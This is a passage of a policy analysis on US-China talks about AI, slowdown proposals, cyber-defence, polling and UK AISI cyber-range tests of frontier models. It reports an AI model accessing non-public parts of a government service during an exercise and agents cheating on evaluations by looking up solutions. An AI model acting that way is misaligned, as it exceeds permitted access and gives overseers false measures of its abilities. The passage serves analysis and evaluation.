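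The official Chinese account, which China's internet regulator republished as *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), is more modest. In it, Xi says the two countries should coordinate to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump lists superintelligence as an area for cooperation, alongside farm goods and energy. The report does not mention military decisions, joint rules or the incident channel.

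Bessent's claim is plausible because it extends the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons and fits Xi's language about human control. But nobody has published a definition of a major military operation or a way to check who ordered one. The claim about joint rules is weaker, because Trump had told Asia-Pacific leaders one day earlier that he opposed regulating AI, and neither Bessent nor the official Chinese report mentioned such rules.

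### Whether the incident channel works

Neither government is known to have announced by the end of November that the channel was open. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public documents did not specify who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

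This could easily happen. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during an internal exercise. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital network in the same way, Chinese investigators would see an intrusion from American machines. American officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident, but only if the company had noticed and told them.

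Chinese officials would then have to decide whether to believe the explanation, since a government caught spying could offer the same one. Records of the agents' actions would make the explanation more convincing, but might reveal how the model works or where the hospital's defences failed. The two governments therefore need to agree in advance on which incidents to report, how quickly, and with what evidence. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thinks cooperation could start with non-sensitive technical information, although distrust may prevent even that.

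A working channel would also help a slowdown agreement, because the parties could use it to raise a suspected breach before threatening sanctions or sabotage. It could not replace verification, because each government reports its own accidents through the channel, and a cheating government would not report a secret training run.

### What Washington wants

Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). In Shenzhen he called the technology "almost completely good", but said it had some bad elements that needed careful management.

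Reports differ on what Trump rejected in that speech. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on the White House press pool, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, has him opposing "globalist" regulation instead. The two words sound alike, but a president who objects only to globalist rules might still accept a deal with China alone or a strong American law, while one who objects to all robust rules would accept neither. Trump's actions so far fit both versions, since neither the White House Accord nor the incident channel limits what any company may build.

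The Trump administration mainly wants to stay ahead in AI. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent argues that the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using. This is the argument for giving defenders a head start, applied to countries, and it gives the administration a security reason as well as an economic one to refuse a slowdown.

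The administration tries to keep that lead through export controls. The most advanced chip Chinese companies can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent describes as second-tier. They could get around this by renting better chips over the internet from data centres in other countries. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) says the measure limits the remote access that several countries can provide to Chinese companies.

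The chip export controls amount to a slowdown that one country imposes on another. They require neither trust nor a treaty, so they appeal to a government that doubts both. But they may make a later treaty harder to verify. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was building its own chip industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. If China made its own chips, inspectors would have to rely on Chinese records to count them, and an American-led coalition could not cut off the supply.

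TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that a Chinese chip, Huawei's Ascend 950, already handles substantial live traffic for one of DeepSeek's models. Running a model is easier than training one, so this does not show that China can train frontier models without Nvidia's chips.

### What Beijing wants

Xi called for human control of AI at both the Washington and Shenzhen meetings. According to the official Chinese report of the Washington talks, republished in 深圳新闻网's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), he also said that the two countries can compete but have more reason to cooperate, and that each should develop its own strengths instead of guarding against the other. He probably had the export controls in mind.

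None of this is a request to slow down. A government can want its officials to control AI and also want better AI as soon as possible. In Shenzhen, Xi described AI and the digital economy as engines of growth and urged other countries to adopt them more widely. So Trump may have been roughly right about the pace of development when he claimed that China also wanted to leave AI where it was, although the two leaders talk about the danger very differently.

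China has made formal proposals for governing AI worldwide. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says all countries have an equal right to develop AI. It opposes forming exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development, and using "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt supply chains. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which would probably be based in Shanghai.

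These proposals suggest that, in return for slowing down, China would want a part in writing the rules and access to chips. Amodei's plan offers neither at the start. The MIRI treaty and whole-lab inspection come closer, since both give China equal standing with the United States. Both also require inspections, and Xi's public remarks at these meetings don't indicate whether he would accept them.

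### How large the American lead is

The United States leads China by much more in compute than in model performance. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, by the research group Epoch AI (2026), compares two of the largest data centres. Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind the best closed models on public release.

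A site with 7% of the capacity has about a fourteenth of the compute. At the sixfold yearly rate of algorithmic progress, its developer should be about 18 months behind, other things being equal. The gap in models is much smaller, partly because Chinese companies learn from American ones, including through distillation. Strong models also don't need the world's largest site, as Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic's training runs showed.

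Both measurements have limits. Two sites do not represent two countries, and companies can combine the compute of several data centres. Raschka's figure covers only released models, and the leading American companies have stronger unreleased ones, so the real gap in capability is probably wider than three months.

### Why a lead can argue for a deal or against one

Gan's model suggests that a pause is harder to keep between equals, so a lead in compute makes a pause safer for the United States. If American officials think they will eventually want a pause, they should seek one while Chinese developers are still short of chips. The United States also has more to offer now, because China would value relief from export controls less once it could make good chips itself.

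The argument against a deal also rests on America's lead over China. If automated research is widening that lead, the United States loses more than China from each month of pause. An American government that mainly fears China will want to use the lead, while one that mainly fears losing control of AI will want to give up some of it for safety. Judging by his remarks, Trump is much closer to the first position.

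Whether China should want a freeze now depends on how it expects its gap with the United States to change. If it is three months behind and both countries advance at the same speed, the gap stays at three months and a freeze gains China nothing in relative terms. If automated research lets American companies advance twice as fast as Chinese ones, they would be 15 months ahead after a year, measured at the Chinese pace. A freeze today would keep the gap at three months, so a Chinese government that expected the gap to widen like this should be eager for one. If it expected Huawei to close the gap in chips within a few years, it would do better to wait.

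China should much prefer a ceiling on AI capability to a freeze on all training, and the United States should much prefer a freeze. A freeze would make the present gap between American and Chinese companies permanent, while a ceiling at the level of the best existing models would let Chinese companies catch up and then stop both countries at the same point. Plan A's cap at the level of top human experts is a ceiling set high enough for American companies to also keep improving their models for a while.

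A slowdown would also leave both countries free to make better use of the models they have. That may suit China, which has more factories to put them in and a president who is urging companies to adopt AI. China's generals would find a freeze harder to accept if they thought the unreleased American models were much better than the public ones. An agreement would probably need a way to show them that this was not so, or to let China catch up.

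### Britain's proposed compact

Britain is the most active of the countries trying to bring the two together. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office (2026) said in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain will use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

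One advantage of the G20 is that the United States and China are both members, so neither would have to join a group led by the other. Xi could sign a statement about human control without changing his stated position. Trump may be harder to persuade, particularly if the word he used in Shenzhen was "globalist". The G20 works by consensus, so the compact will probably contain only what the most reluctant member accepts. G20 declarations are also not legally binding.

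None of the four subjects is a limit on the pace of development. Incident disclosure would be the most useful for a later slowdown. If G20 members agreed on what counts as a serious incident and what to report about it, the United States and China could use the same definitions in their own channel. Independent checks would also help if countries accepted each other's test results, because a limit on capability requires a shared way to measure capability.

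### The new US Congress

The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale (2026) expects AI to top the agenda, with hearings and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*). According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation is much more likely than before, partly because campaign groups that favour AI safety did well and industry-funded groups did poorly.

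Any such law would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses, which the Democrats cannot reach without many Republican votes. Overriding a veto is difficult, but Congress did it in January 2021, when Trump vetoed the annual defence bill. Members often attach technology measures to that bill because few want to vote against it.

Congress has less power over a treaty. Only the president can negotiate one, and the Senate needs a two-thirds vote to approve it. But Congress could prepare for one by funding research on verification and requiring American companies to admit embedded evaluators, which would build much of the American half of an inspection system. It could also use subpoenas to reveal how fast companies' unreleased models are improving, which voters and foreign governments now learn mostly from the companies themselves.

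### What polls find

Surveys in the United States and Britain have found large majorities in favour of caution on AI. Gallup asked Americans in spring 2025 to choose between safety and speed, and the Future of Life Institute asked them about superhuman AI later that year. YouGov polled British adults for ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI. The closest equivalent among large surveys for China is a 2024 Ipsos survey that compared attitudes to AI in 32 countries.

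| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for rules, 9% for speed |
| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, developers should build superhuman AI | 64% only once it is proved safe, or never; 5% quickly and without regulation |
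| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Whether to outlaw AI that is smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
| Ipsos, spring 2024 | About 1,000 people in most large countries, online | Whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks | 83% agree in China, 39% in the United States |

All four polls predate the Hugging Face incident and the employees' statement, so opinion may have changed since. They also measure different things. Gallup's question pairs speed with weaker data security, which makes speed less attractive, and it does not cover a pause or mention China. Americans who want rules at home may change their minds if they hear that a rival will not follow them, a worry that an international agreement is supposed to remove.

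Small changes in wording can greatly change poll results. After the 2023 open letter, YouGov told Americans that technology leaders had called for a six-month pause because of serious risks, and 69% supported one. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked about a pause and offered a neutral answer, 51% supported it and 25% opposed it. Supporters outnumbered opponents in both polls, but the difference in support is large enough to matter to a politician.

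The Chinese figure is weak evidence of whether people there would accept a slowdown, because someone can like AI products and still want stricter limits on the most powerful models. Ipsos surveyed its Chinese respondents online, and they were more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. People in China may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Still, sampling alone probably doesn't explain a gap of 44 percentage points, which suggests that Xi faces less public pressure to slow AI than an American president does.

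### How far opinion has moved policy

Voters have had the clearest effect on data centres. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local measures in ten states to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Unlike poll answers, these votes are binding. But opponents mostly complained about electricity bills, water and air pollution, so many might accept a data centre that was cleaner or farther away. A developer who loses in one county can also try another.

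National policy has moved much less. The White House Accord and the incident channel followed weeks of public warnings from AI companies and politicians, which may have encouraged Trump to do something visible. Sixteen days after his party's heavy defeat in the midterms, he was still promising in Shenzhen to prevent any regulation that would stifle AI. According to Transformer, AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local races, so he had little reason to conclude from the defeat that voters wanted slower AI.

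The British government has also moved more slowly than its voters seem to want. In the same YouGov poll, 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before release. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If Britain waits for the G20, its own law will depend on whether the United States and China can agree.

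Most forecasts of a slowdown agreement are impressions rather than numerical estimates. Amodei would like a global, verifiable pause but thinks it very unlikely. Chan expects cooperation to begin with small technical exchanges, if it begins at all. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where AsiaOne expected tariffs and the trade truce to be the unresolved issues.

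## The case for putting cyber-defence first

Trump and Xi have agreed to talk about AI accidents but not about limits on AI, and defenders can act without waiting for a broader agreement. The argument for putting defence first has four premises: capable attackers will exist whatever agreements governments sign, a country can defend itself without a rival's consent, known measures stop most attacks, and AI helps defenders at least as much as attackers.

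### Attackers outside any agreement

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan compare controls on AI with controls on nuclear weapons. Bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, whereas the main techniques for building AI are public and states can match the frontier within months. Keeping dangerous AI scarce would therefore take increasingly intrusive rules, covering open-weight models, paid access and perhaps the movement of researchers, and one invention that made training cheaper could still make those rules ineffective. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it.

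The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint call to action in June 2026. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) interprets this as a sign that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep strong hacking tools from malicious users. The safeguards on open-weight models do little to stop these users. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in one evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

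The premise is almost certainly true of existing models, because no treaty can recall them. It is weaker for future models, because Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a capability spreads quickly once somebody has built it, and a slowdown agreement would delay that first step. They also underrate chips, which physically limit the training of frontier models, though they limit running them much less. Even so, delaying better models would help little if Bianco is right that they would add little to attackers' skill.

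In *Secure What Is Already Here*, the security specialist Rob T. Lee (2026) doubts that attackers could easily use AI to seize the internet. In 2016 the Mirai botnet made Twitter, Reddit and Netflix unreachable for most of a day, using hijacked cameras and video recorders that cost its operators nothing. The operators of an AI botnet would have to pay to run its model. If they used a company's model, the company could log the botnet's activity and close the account, while an open-weight model would require their own chips and electricity.

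This doubt is reasonable for an attack on the whole internet, but smaller attacks are cheap. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that one long attempt on a simulated company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. Attackers can also steal computing time. The only costs Lee could find for the Hugging Face incident fell on the people who investigated it or cleaned up. METR and Redwood Research spent about $400,000 on AI use to reconstruct the attack, and OpenAI's clean-up took three million chip-hours, worth between $4 million and $15 million.

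### Consent from everyone else

A country that secures its hospitals' computers is safer whether or not its rivals do the same. It does not have to check that they are complying with a treaty, and the work also protects against criminals who do not use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan add that resilience, unlike limits on what companies may release, does not restrict people who have done no harm. They recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and online banking came to depend on encryption.

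Cyber-defence is difficult because it needs thousands of organisations at home to cooperate. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are poorly defended, and that the US government is bad at the work required, including passing laws, funding improvements and coordinating agencies. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) calls the weakest organisations "trailing-edge". They depend on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to adopt good practice.

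Such organisations also face a small version of the problem between states. A clinic that skips an update saves money, but others bear some of the harm, because intruders can use its computers to attack them. A government can pay the clinic to update or fine it for refusing, but it cannot do either to a rival power. This premise is therefore convincing as a claim about what is possible, but less so as a forecast of what governments will do.

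### Ordinary attacks and ordinary defences

Hutchins gives two early examples of very fast attacks. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, infected about a tenth of the internet within a day. In 2003 the SQL Slammer worm doubled the number of infected machines every 8.5 seconds and reached almost every vulnerable machine in under ten minutes. Nobody could have responded in time, so the only useful defences were those already in place.

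According to flyingpenguin's *Fighting AI Speed is Like Trying to Outswim Loch Ness Monster*, the measures Hutchins favours include protecting stored passwords, changing them regularly, dividing networks into sections and automatically isolating infected machines. Most of these limit what an intruder can reach. Suppose a company has 1,000 computers on one network with a shared administrator password. An intruder who gets that password from one machine can control them all. If the company divides the network into 20 equal sections with separate passwords, the same intruder gets 50 machines and must break through another barrier to reach more. These divisions limit the damage even if the intruder used a flaw that nobody else knows about, which the company could not have patched. A security executive quoted by Computer Weekly recommends planning for the first intrusion to succeed.

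Patching also doesn't stop attackers from deceiving people. Emotet, a criminal network that had infected 1.6 million systems by 2021, spread by sending emails from its victims' accounts, sometimes as replies in real conversations.

However, the worms Hutchins describes repeated a fixed method and stopped wherever it failed, while an AI agent can try something else. The examples show that defences can cope with speed, but they are much weaker evidence that defences can cope with an attacker that adapts or finds new flaws. flyingpenguin agrees with the recommendations but objects that Hutchins accepts a security company's figures on how fast intruders spread and rejects its figure, from the same data, on how many attackers use AI.

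Stopping most attacks may also not be enough. Defences that stop 99% of 1,000 attempts let ten through. If AI lets criminals make 10,000 attempts, the same defences let 100 through, and they would have to stop 99.9% to bring the number back to ten. Cheaper AI attacks may make the least difference to operations by the most skilled attackers, since Lee expects states to keep people in charge of spying that must stay hidden for years.

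### Removing the flaws

Defenders can remove flaws one at a time or make whole kinds of flaw impossible. They already use automatic tools to find individual flaws. A fuzzer, for example, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs and records which ones make it crash. Kapoor and Narayanan note that such tools have for years found flaws faster than people can, and are free to everyone, including criminals. The tools became mainly defensive, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems than attackers do.

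A software fix protects only the people who install it, and publishing one can help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used an open-weight model to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

Safer programming languages prevent some security flaws. In C, an older language, a mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it should not touch, and attackers exploit this to take control. Newer languages such as Rust rule out most of these mistakes. Microsoft and Google have each blamed memory errors for about 70% of the serious flaws in some of their main products, so the benefit could be large. The obstacle has been the cost of rewriting old software, but AI could now do this work at scale, according to *AI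 In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder*. Rewritten software can still contain other mistakes, such as showing one patient's records to another.

Formal verification goes further. Engineers write a precise description of what a program must do and prove mathematically that the code always does it. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which has fewer than 10,000 lines of code and took about 20 person-years to prove. A web browser has tens of millions of lines, so proofs on that scale would need AI to do nearly all the work. Even then, a proof covers only the behaviour in the description, so it would not stop an employee from giving a password to a convincing caller.

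Developers can also give defenders a new model before anyone else, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that this helps only if defenders can quickly decide which flaws matter and repair them. Bianco thinks models have improved faster than defenders' ability to use them, and that better software around existing models may now help more than new models would. This view weakens Bianco's own claim that a slowdown would make little difference to security, because a slowdown would give defenders time to learn to use the models they have.

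### Why more investment may help attackers first

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid review by the main US scientific advisory body, expects AI to favour attackers at first. AI can easily speed up finding flaws, writing attacks and deceiving staff. Defenders' work takes longer because they have to check alerts, coordinate teams and repair systems that people are using. Eventually defenders may gain more, because AI can check their systems continuously and they can see much more of those systems than an outsider can. *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from the think tank CSET, also says defenders could gain an advantage, but that this is "far from guaranteed". *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists 44 likely effects and concludes that there is no single answer to whether AI favours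 attackers or defenders.

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) give a mathematical reason to expect attackers to gain first and defenders later as both sides find more flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender finds D and fixes them. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, which on average is A × (N − D) / N. If each side finds 10 flaws out of 100, on average only one will be the same, so the attacker can use the other 9. If each finds 50, the attacker can use 25 on average, and if each finds all 100, the attacker can use none.

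When attackers and defenders both put more effort into finding software flaws, the attacker benefits until each side has found half of them, and the defender benefits after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in invasions. When both armies are small, the attacker can break through gaps in the defender's line, but when both are large enough, the defender can hold the whole border.

The argument relies on defenders fixing every flaw they find. The table adds a case in which 30% of systems never receive fixes and gives the average number of usable flaws per system.

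| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable flaws if every system is fixed | Usable flaws if 30% of systems never are |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.3 |
| 50 | 25 | 32.5 |
| 75 | 18.8 | 35.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 30 |

If 30% of systems go unfixed, defenders lose almost all of their later advantage. If at least half never receive fixes, every increase in effort favours the attacker.

Publishing fixes for software flaws protects a well-run bank that installs them, but it can make an old hospital computer that never updates less safe, because attackers can learn about the flaws from the fixes. Suppose an attacker and a defender each find 50 flaws, and about 25 of these are the same. Once the defender publishes its fixes, the attacker can use about 75 flaws against the hospital computer, instead of 50.

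Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides search independently. New code would delay the defenders' advantage, while similar AI tools would bring it forward by leading both sides to the same flaws. They cite the security researcher Eric Rescorla, who argues instead that attackers rarely find the flaws that defenders fix. If a program has 10,000 flaws and each side finds 100, fixing the defender's 100 removes, on average, only one of the attacker's. The two views differ mainly over how many flaws remain. Nobody knows what share of the total was found in Project Glasswing, so its ten thousand flaws don't settle the question.

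### The defenders' head start

If AI helps attackers first, defenders need access to each new capability early enough to use it. AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Overall ability | 93 days |
| Edwards and Emberson, January–May 2026 | Overall ability | Four months on average |
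| Lee and Barry, 16 October 2026 | Cybersecurity | Six to seven months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | Four to seven months |

Raschka measures the lag as the time since a publicly released closed model first reached the score of the best open-weight model. The lag was only 64 days when the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), both from Epoch AI, compared models on Epoch's own indexes. AISI's tests showed a cybersecurity lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 and a shorter one by the summer of 2026.

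Open models may be further behind closed ones than public tests suggest, as *How far behind are open models* finds that these tests understate the lag by almost half. Companies' stronger unreleased models add to defenders' head start only if defenders can use them. Criminals who get round the safeguards on a closed model don't have to wait for open models to catch up.

The length of the head start matters because patching takes time. Suppose defenders patch half of the remaining exposed systems every two months.

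| Head start | Still exposed if patching starts at once | If finding and fixing the flaws takes two months first | If patching starts at once but 10% of systems never receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 35% | 71% | 42% |
| 6 months | 12.5% | 25% | 21% |
| 12 months | 1.6% | 3.1% | 11% |

These rates are assumptions, but they show why the difference between a three-month and a six-month head start matters. They also show that a longer head start helps less with systems that nobody updates. Those systems need other protection, such as disconnection from the internet.

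Losing the head start does not necessarily bring disaster. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) judged that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Claude Mythos, the model behind Project Glasswing, but saw little public sign of harm more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. Lambert became less confident after a wave of critical flaws came to light in October.

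### Who has to slow down

A slowdown can lengthen the defenders' head start, but only if it covers the developers who are catching up. Suppose followers who publish their weights are six months behind the leader. The leader has just reached one level of cyber-attack ability and, at normal speed, would reach the next in six months. The table shows what happens if some developers slow to half speed, assuming that defenders get the leader's models immediately and attackers have to wait for the followers to publish theirs.

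| Who slows down | Head start on the present ability | Leader reaches the next ability | Followers reach the next ability | Head start on the next ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6 months | Month 6 | Month 12 | 6 months |
| Leader only | 6 months | Month 12 | Month 12 | None |
| Followers only | 12 months | Month 6 | Month 24 | 18 months |
| Both | 12 months | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |

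If only the leader slows down, attackers get the present ability no later than before, and defenders lose their head start on the next one. In practice, defenders would lose somewhat less of it, because followers learn partly from the leader and would have less to copy. If the followers slow down too, defenders wait longer for the next ability but have twice as long to prepare for its spread. At the assumed patching rate, the extra time cuts the share of exposed systems from 12.5% to 1.6%.

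An agreement that included Chinese developers would also give defenders more time, which complicates the choice between the two responses. If only American companies slowed down, defenders would gain no extra time against abilities those companies had already reached. Developers behind the frontier could also give defenders a longer head start by continuing their research but publishing their model weights later. Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose heavy restrictions, accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time if governments do it well.

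### Protecting weights from states

The head start can end as soon as a model is stolen. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove the model's safeguards and distribute it widely, and that a rival state could erase years of technological advantage by stealing it and intensify the AI race.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND, 2024) identifies 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it could probably stop.

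| Security level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

Protection at the higher levels has to work even after an intruder gets in. For example, a developer can keep the weights in a few guarded places and limit how fast data can leave. A model of 200 gigabytes would take a little over two days to copy out at one megabyte a second, but more than seven months at ten kilobytes a second. Such a limit is harder to apply to computers that serve millions of customers, because the model's ordinary answers need a faster connection than the limit allows.

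*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements for the highest security level. Its first version focuses on buildings, hardware and staff, which developers must plan years ahead, and aims for protection against states by 2028 or 2029. Several generations of models will appear before then, so Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national effort to reach that level sooner.

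Research methods are harder to protect than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a spy can learn some of them from a short conversation or a glance at a screen. A rival who steals a method still has to train a model with it, so protecting the weights preserves part of the head start even when the method leaks.

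## Tests of AI in cyberattack and cyber-defence

Researchers can check Bianco's claim that newer models add little to attackers' skill by letting different models attack the same simulated network.

### How a cyber range works

A cyber range is a controlled simulation of a real computer network. AISI gives an AI agent a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and leaves it to work alone over many steps. One of its ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a small company's network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones and a model gets credit for each one it reaches. This lets testers compare models that never finish the attack. They repeat the attack several times because a model that succeeds once may fail the next time.

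Testers also limit how many tokens (fragments of text) a model may use. AISI found that raising this limit changes how capable a model appears, so a model may fail a test only because the limit was too low.

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and AISI has found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to collect 27 "flags", pieces of text hidden on a practice network. It collected 19, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14. Testers need to read the record of what an agent did as well as its score.

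### From a weak network to a hardened one

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step network attack test, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network was small and poorly defended, and AISI deliberately left a way through it.

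AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview also completed a second range, Cooling Tower. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The simulated company follows many standard defensive practices, and AISI did not plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models compromised Zero Energy in every completed run.

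| Reported | Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
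| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, attacks on 100 similar networks would cost less than $17,000. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. This doesn't prove that it always succeeds, but a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12.

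These results contradict Bianco's expectation, at least for attacks on a whole network. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never succeeded, although AISI thinks more time, a bigger token budget or different instructions might have helped it. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the test, reports a smaller but still large improvement. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Bianco may still be right that older models find plenty of flaws in old code, but the speed of frontier development matters to an organisation that has already done the basics.

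The conditions of the Zero Energy test mostly favoured the attacker. AISI switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse to help with hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the network had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, but not login details. The test therefore resembles an attack by someone who already has a foothold in the network, and it cannot show whether the models would have got in from outside or gone undetected.

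Because the safeguards were switched off, the test is a good guide to what a thief could do with stolen weights, but a poor one to what an ordinary customer could do. The lack of security staff is a more serious limitation, because a real team could disconnect an intruder at any point in a 15-hour attack. The network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search. AISI regards the result as a minimum, because a range that a model always completes cannot measure how much more the model could do.

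OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability "Critical" if, for example, the model can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. AISI's results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold. OpenAI had promised to pause development at that level until it had better controls. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserved a version with fewer refusals for approved security users, so it evidently considered these controls good enough.

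### Finding and repairing flaws

Tests of defence are harder to build than tests of attack. A tester can score an attack by checking whether the agent retrieved the protected data. Scoring a repair takes many more checks, because the repair must remove the flaw without breaking anything else.

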